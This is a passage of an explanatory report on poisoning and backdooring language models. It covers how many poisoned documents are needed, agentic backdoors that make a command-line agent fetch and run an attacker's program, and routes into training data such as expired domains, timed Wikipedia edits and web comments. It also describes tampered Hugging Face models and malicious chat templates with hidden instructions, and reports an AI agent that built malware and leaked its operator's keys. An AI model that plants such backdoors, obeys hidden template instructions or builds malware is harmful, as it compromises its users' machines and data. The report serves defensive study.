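The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion. An attacker who assumed that poisoning requires a fixed percentage of the training data would have expected to need over 20 times as many documents for the larger model.

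The result also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' lower doses. Their gibberish attack became reliable somewhere between 100,000 and one million tokens, a range that includes 420,000. The agreement is only rough because the two studies used different documents and measured success at different stages. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the true minimum for their design could be anywhere in that gap.

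### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, to check that the result wasn't peculiar to gibberish. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Starting from a copy saved halfway through, they continued training with some poisoned text mixed in. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

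The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in a single update. Poisoned examples scattered across a web crawl would seldom be so concentrated.

The researchers also inserted poison at three different points in Pythia's training: about a quarter of the way through, halfway and almost at the end. With the learning rate (the size of each weight update) held constant, the attack reached a high success rate in every case after four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,000 examples in total. The number needed therefore isn't always 250, but the study found that for a particular attack it hardly grows when the developer adds clean data.

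After at least 1,700 further updates on clean text, the backdoor that made the model switch to German worked less often, though the decline was slow and depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Clean training could also help the attacker. Right after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. Further training soon corrected this while the real trigger still worked, so poison from early in training may be harder to notice.

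Training aimed at the planted behaviour was much more effective. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers brought the attack's success rate close to zero, though the researchers had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to train against. The 72-model experiment ended with pretraining, so it doesn't show that the effect of 250 documents would survive the further training needed to produce a finished assistant.

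The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples was still the main influence on whether the attack succeeded. They also planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune online. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

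They fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results. For a dataset of m examples, of which b are poisoned,

success rate ≈ (2/m)^(0.9^b)

Solving this for b shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of m. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit their data about as well, so it would be unwise to extend this one to datasets of trillions of tokens.

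Other settings made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and 100,000 clean examples followed, the backdoor almost disappeared.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, in 161 runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. These results support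 the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed was several times higher than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The clean data still mattered, because with too little of it the hidden behaviour also appeared without the trigger. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore risks discovery.

### A backdoor in an agent

Gibberish is easy to measure, but few attackers would go to much trouble to produce it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous attack, which aimed to make an agent that works on the command line download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace the program at any time, so a single backdoor would give lasting control over what happened on the victim's machine.

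The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of fine-tuning on sample answers, preference training for safety and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker in this scenario controls only the planted documents and knows nothing about the later stages of training.

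Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first kind, which follows Zhang and colleagues, imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The second kind stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a forum answer, a manual page or a note about a software change. An AI model wrote 500,000 of these documents, one for each combination of 20 subject areas, 500 topics per area and 50 styles.

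They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, as in a prompt injection. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers.

The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model at the full dose, after all post-training.

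| Trigger | Rule stated in prose | Imitated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Unusual characters | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The 92.7% figure therefore needs careful interpretation. In a single attempt, the file-path trigger worked 50.9% of the time and the unusual characters worked 1.8% of the time. If each attempt with the unusual characters had the same independent 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. They did so on only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts, and repeated attempts failed on most of the others.

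The advantage of stated rules is more surprising, since imitated conversations look more like the situation the agent will face. Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. They think a stated rule works more like a fact about the world, which nothing in the clean post-training contradicts. Whether or not this hypothesis is right, stated rules were the stronger poison here, and they are also harder to filter out because they are written as ordinary prose rather than fake transcripts.

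Post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the file-path trigger and stated rules, fine-tuning on sample answers raised the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Later preference training and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. The trigger also worked on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

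Without the trigger, the finished models produced the malicious command in 0.0% of attempts on ordinary command-line tasks and in at most 0.06% of attempts on the test prompts with the unusual characters removed. The poisoned models matched clean ones on tests of general ability.

The success rate rose steeply with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The exact figures are less certain than the trend, because three training runs of the middle model gave results from 24.4% to 83.5%. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning during fine-tuning, across 24 models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw such a trend only for the backdoor that made models repeat their prompts. Graf and colleagues got a contrary result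 in 2026, which the next section describes.

Lower doses weakened the attack sharply. Using the unusual characters and a single training run at each dose, Hu and colleagues measured these success rates in the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
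| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The 20.0% is from the best of the three runs that averaged 10.5%. The slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise, though the same prompts without the trigger produced no malicious commands. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents at all three model sizes, and the finished agents never ran the attacker's command.

### Does the number or the percentage matter?

Document counts are hard to compare between the two studies, so Hu and colleagues' attack, which fails with 250 documents and needs 0.1% of the data to work well, does not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match. The 0.1% dose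 is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the dose in the gibberish experiment.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison, in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 of up to 260 billion | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million of 100 billion | Survived post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 1 million of 100 billion | 4.8% more harmful content |
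| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, unusual characters | 500,000 of 100 billion | 1.4% of prompts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, file path | 100 million of 100 billion | 92.7% of prompts, after post-training |

Teaching a model a complex behaviour that survives post-training most likely takes far more poison than teaching it to output gibberish. This is compatible with a near-constant number, because Souly and colleagues claim only that the dose for a given attack doesn't grow with the dataset, which leaves room for different attacks to need different doses.

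Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't show whether their attack follows this rule. All three models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% dose was always 100 million tokens. A developer with ten times as much data can't tell from these results whether an attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens or a billion.

A few side experiments did vary the amount of data, by giving each model a dataset suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the unusual characters, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). The largest model should have had the highest rate if only the number of poisoned documents mattered and larger models were more vulnerable. Dilution by clean data could explain its low rate. The result could also be chance, since each figure comes from one training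 run and results varied widely between runs elsewhere in the study.

The evidence that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples therefore comes mainly from simple behaviours and fine-tuning, where it is strong. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, repeated their runs and found the same pattern in several kinds of model. It is still unknown whether the number also stays nearly constant for a backdoor that makes a finished agent run commands.

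### Frontier models

The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. The earlier estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters is about 42 times as much text. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of a dataset that size. Their results give some reason to think that this would still be enough to make the model produce gibberish, because a twentyfold increase in clean data made no difference, but they didn't test a further fortyfold increase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could make a frontier model steal data.

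Larger models learn more from rare examples, which should make them easier to poison, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the rise in attack success levelling off. However, frontier developers do far more post-training than any of these studies did, which could make poisoning less effective. Many also add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, so it is also unclear whether poisoned data could train an agent to adapt its attack to the machine it is working on, or to write subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits.

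All of these experiments also placed the poison directly in the training set. A real attacker might have to publish many more than 250 documents to get 250 past the developer's filters.

Outside researchers can't easily close the gap in scale, because pretraining is expensive. Even the 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end chips. Developers of frontier models are better placed to do so, and Zhang and colleagues propose that these developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished model.

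## How poison reaches training sets and published models

An outside attacker has to get poisoned data through a crawl and a curation pipeline that other people run. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large research literature assumed attackers could do this. They found two ways an attacker could be confident of succeeding.

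### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million captions, each with the web address of its picture, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

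Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets of this kind. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in each of them for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. New datasets had the same weakness. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures, because some domains had expired during the almost one year its makers spent collecting it.

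The attack can only affect people who have yet to download the datasets. To measure how many downloads were still happening, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message and logged the traffic. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

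"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no sign that anyone had actually poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains that it links to. The researchers searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in an older dataset, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one changed picture.

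The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file at all. If the dataset's makers publish a hash for each picture, a developer can discard every download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to check hashes. But three more datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

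Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A developer who wants the largest possible dataset therefore has a reason to leave hash checking off.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

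Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training set. However, Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling the live site and instead offers them snapshots, which it takes of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit that is in place when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverses it a few minutes later.

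An attacker can predict that moment. The program goes through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at a speed that hardly varies from one snapshot to the next, and Wikipedia publishes the starting time. For any article,

copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions of snapshot times were correct to within about 30 minutes. They then studied 18 months of edit history and found that roughly a third of reversals took more than an hour. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Smaller editions were often easier targets, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, because their snapshots finish sooner and are easier to predict.

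The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably ban or slow down anyone who tried this on a large scale. But their estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few obscure articles could try again at every snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimate that editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

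Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the OLMo 3 models. An attacker who controlled 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would control about 0.004% of all the documents in the dataset. That is far below the 0.1% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) thought an attacker could reach by editing Wikipedia alone, but still many times more than 250 documents.

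### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, and many of these let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They split the journey into steps and multiplied the chances:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first step, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments on archived pages with their own, without posting anything on real websites. The planted comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They ran these pages through the software that produced Dolma 3. The extraction program, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The last step applied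 three filters: simple rules about things like length and repetition, a check that the page is in English, and a classifier that scores its quality.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English check | 40.4% | 0.28% |
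| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them. They score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the article above it, and the low rate doesn't show that the filters detected the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. They also had an AI model revise planted comments over several rounds to suit the filters, but this didn't noticeably improve survival.

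Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack look more powerful than it is, because it assumes that an attacker tries to comment on every page in the crawl. The number of comments needed for a particular attack is more informative.

### What 250 documents would take

At Graf and colleagues' rates, getting the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor into a training set would require

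250 ÷ 0.00134 ≈ 190,000 pages sampled from the crawl

Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times. That figure follows from Graf and colleagues' rates but isn't in their paper, which gives only a rough range of 100,000 to a million pages.

The real number could be higher or lower. In a separate count of pages with comments, about 23% let people post without an account. Without a quicker way of searching, an attacker who relied on such pages would have to go through more than 800,000 random pages to find 6,300 of them. Moderators and spam filters would delete some of the comments before a crawler arrived, and an experiment on archived pages can't measure how many. Dolma 3's developers publish their data filters, so the attacker could improve the odds by choosing pages that already pass them. An attack on a company with a secret pipeline would be harder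 to plan, and the survival rate might be quite different from 0.13%.

A bigger problem is length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50, so 250 comments would contain roughly 12,500 tokens of poison, about 3% of the amount in that experiment. Longer comments might make up the difference but might also be easier for a moderator to spot. Graf and colleagues also measured the survival of fluent comments, whereas Souly and colleagues planted long runs of random tokens. The arithmetic shows that a determined person with commenting software could plausibly get hundreds of short texts into a training set, but not that they could plant the gibberish backdoor this way.

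### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that automated online advertising doesn't work as a way to get poison into Common Crawl, though it looks like an easier route because anyone can pay to have their text appear on thousands of websites. In this kind of advertising, a network fills a space on the page when a visitor arrives. Common Crawl saves the page before its scripts run, so the space is still empty. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

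Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, as some other crawlers do. Most of the slots now held an advertisement, but usually inside a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. About 5.6% of the slots put text on the page itself, but this text was Google's suggested links and stray bits of code, and none of it came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner publishes directly. Those are ordinary text, so a crawler could collect them, but an attacker would have to persuade each owner to publish them.

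Some developers add another step to curation and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, using a small OpenAI model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They planted four kinds of poison, with at least 250 pages for each:

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
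| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated question after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful answer survived on 70.0% of pages, but without its trigger it no longer creates a backdoor in the model. Rewriting therefore works well against strange strings but poorly against fluent claims. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, a rule about file paths stated in ordinary prose, would probably respond to rewriting more like the fluent claims, though neither study tested this.

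### Larger models and fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to find out whether poisoned comments affect a model. For three pairs of rival companies, they planted text that favoured one company over the other, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. They then gave each model new sentences in two versions, with the names swapped, and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

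The next table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. Fine-tuning used only clean conversations.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
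| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, model size made almost no difference to the bias at the higher dose. Fine-tuning then removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The poison in these tests was written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the bias in the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

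Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend from Graf and colleagues, with a command-running backdoor succeeding far more often in larger models after post-training. If both trends continued, frontier models would be fairly safe from planted opinions but the most exposed to planted commands.

Both could be true, because the attacks differ. A bias without a trigger affects a model's answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes those answers. Hu and colleagues' post-training data never included the trigger, so nothing in it worked directly against the backdoor. The tests also differ, since Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences, while Hu and colleagues looked for commands that the agent produced.

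The amount of poison can't explain why the bias faded in larger models. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data, so at any percentage their largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest. If the bias depends on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues argue, this should have made the larger models more biased. It may well have done so at the lowest percentage before fine-tuning, where the effect rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points.

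Other evidence suggests that planted opinions do not always fade in larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), from whom Graf and colleagues took their pairs of companies, planted preferences that survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues also used just 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points may be due to chance.

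Extrapolating from model size alone is probably a mistake. Post-training, and whether it happens to affect the planted behaviour, seems to matter at least as much. To test this properly, researchers would need to plant both a bias and a triggered command in the same models, then apply the same post-training.

### Tools that people have deployed

Some people already poison training data openly, as a protest. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit discussions of tools for doing this, then traced the output of several tools into public datasets.

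The best-known tool, Nightshade, lets artists make small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong association. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the results for one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. Later researchers found that protections of this kind weaken after simple processing, such as enlarging the picture. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues discuss Nightshade but didn't test it, because they concentrated on text and code.

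Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages. It fills the pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. The sentences seem plausible at first but soon lose coherence. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, and any effect on a model is a bonus. Researchers tested a similar tool, Iocaine, on their own computers. When they stopped their crawler after 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit.

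Poison Fountain aims to harm the models themselves. Its anonymous makers say on its website that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the group's members work for major US AI companies. According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, Briefly's repost of The Register's article, they took the idea from the finding that a few documents can be enough to poison a model. Website owners who join set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests on to the project, which answers each one with freshly generated text or code.

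Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these answers in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. Defects in the code included conditions that did the reverse of what they should and calls to functions that don't exist. Six language models given the same task agreed poorly with the human reviewers, so a developer couldn't simply hand the checking over to one of them.

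The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's output through the published curation rules for several training sets. Under the rules for StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain code that passed, 65.2% was defective. The rules check things like length and syntax, and Poison Fountain's code almost always has valid syntax.

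Results for text varied much more. These are the shares that passed each of three pipelines:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM pipeline removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed nearly all of the real technical documentation that the text resembles. The filters responded to the format rather than the errors. In another test, the researchers rebuilt a home-made tarpit and varied only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. The share of text that passed the FineWeb pipeline ranged from 16.4% to 91.9%.

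Protest tools might be unusual, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with three poisoning attacks from earlier research that are known to change a model's behaviour. In every case, the pass rate for poisoned documents was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the clean originals.

### Getting into a dataset and damaging a model

The output of these tools has reached public archives. In the first six monthly crawls of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses announced on Reddit. Nepenthes produced 495 of them, a blogger's home-made tarpit produced 55, and Poison Fountain produced 14. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses, so these documents are weak evidence of how many other website owners use such tools. The only independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could identify didn't appear in Common Crawl.

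They also searched FineWeb, a widely used training set built from Common Crawl. The version they searched predates Poison Fountain, but the two crawls they examined contained 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which reached the finished dataset. That is about the expected number, since roughly 3% of archived Nepenthes pages passed their reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline. The two crawls contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb.

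Nobody has shown that any of this has harmed a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, and a single page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to matter. The 250-document result inspired Poison Fountain but is a poor guide to how well it might work. In that experiment, every poisoned document linked the same trigger to the same behaviour, so each one reinforced the others. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one answer to the next, and a third of its code has no obvious defect. Its effect would probably be closer to a general loss of quality, which depends more on the share of bad data.

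The ten Poison Fountain programs in Common Crawl face a further obstacle to reaching StarCoder2, because its developers take their training data from code repositories, not web pages. Someone would have to upload the programs to a site like GitHub, and a tool for doing this, Slopinator, already exists.

These measurements could help an attacker with a specific goal more than the protesters' tools have helped the protesters. Public filters let fluent but false text through at roughly the same rate as similar honest text. Producing enough consistent poison in enough places is harder, and few of the protesters seem to be trying. Only 4.6% of the actions against AI that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in these communities involved data poisoning. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it.

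### Tampered models on public repositories

An attacker can skip the training set and publish a model that is already harmful. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories, and anyone can open an account. A malicious upload may contain altered weights, which make the model misbehave, or ordinary malware packaged with the model, which attacks the computer of whoever runs it. The two require different checks, though news reports often call both "poisoned models".

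PoisonGPT is the standard example of altered weights. In 2023 two employees of Mithril Security, a French company, took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and made it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. As Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, explain, they used a method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a kind of lookup table and adds a small correction:

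W′ = W + u vᵀ

The vector v responds to the model's internal representation of the chosen subject, and u pushes the output towards the new answer. For most other subjects the correction is close to zero, so the model behaves as before. The method needs no poisoned documents and no further training.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the altered model under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they revealed what they had done. The model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, but that is a benchmark for toxic language and wouldn't be expected to reveal a false claim about the moon. Their broader point that benchmarks can miss such changes still holds, since no benchmark can include every fact that someone might change. Mithril had a commercial interest in the demonstration because it was developing a product to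 certify where models come from.

An attacker can also alter a model's weights by fine-tuning it. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open model with ten training examples for less than $100, according to a summary by ThreatCluster, a security news service. Souly and colleagues needed more examples in their fine-tuning experiments, but someone who runs the training can choose settings that make the poison more effective.

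HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malware case from May 2026. OpenAI had recently released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS copied the model's description almost word for word onto its own Hugging Face page, which told users to run a script that supposedly loaded the model. On Windows, the script quietly downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. This compromised the victim's computer even if they never used the model.

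The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed two automatic-looking patterns. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

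A repository published as a model may contain malware instead. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a Hugging Face account whose uploads included a program for stealing passwords and keys in place of weights. An AI agent had built the files and tested them on its own machine, and the testing leaked its operator's keys to the internet. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

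Malware scanners and careful readers can find a hostile script because it has to contain instructions that a computer will carry out. Altered weights are harder to detect because they are numbers like all the others in the file. Users can protect themselves from hostile scripts by loading only the weights and refusing to run code from the repository, but this doesn't protect them from altered weights.

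Attackers have also started to tamper with parts of model files other than the weights. Many people who run models on their own computers use the GGUF file format, which includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models of this kind with 2,428 downloads between them. In some, the template added a hidden instruction to make an agent download and run a script when a certain phrase appeared. In others, it instructed the model to begin each answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked malware from unused space at the end of the same file.

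The hidden instruction with its trigger phrase behaves like a backdoor, but the model wasn't trained to respond to the trigger. It receives an instruction that the user can't see, much as in a prompt injection, except that the instruction comes with the model. Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds these files with a clean template and the same weights, which works only because the attackers didn't change the weights.

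## Finding and removing a backdoor

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A developer usually tests a model by giving it thousands of ordinary questions and scoring the answers. A backdoored model passes because it behaves normally without the trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones, which taught the models to include a chosen word, such as the name of a country, in one type of creative writing. In the configuration that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 did this more than 70% of the time. Yet their scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' by one percentage point on average, and the word appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

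Searching blindly for the trigger is hopeless. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

possible triggers of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. With an image classifier, a defender can adjust the pixels gradually towards a trigger, but text has no half-steps between one token and the next.

The trigger may not be a single fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor that responds to several short strings scattered across a conversation, and another that activates when someone fine-tunes the model.

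### The Sleeper Agents experiment

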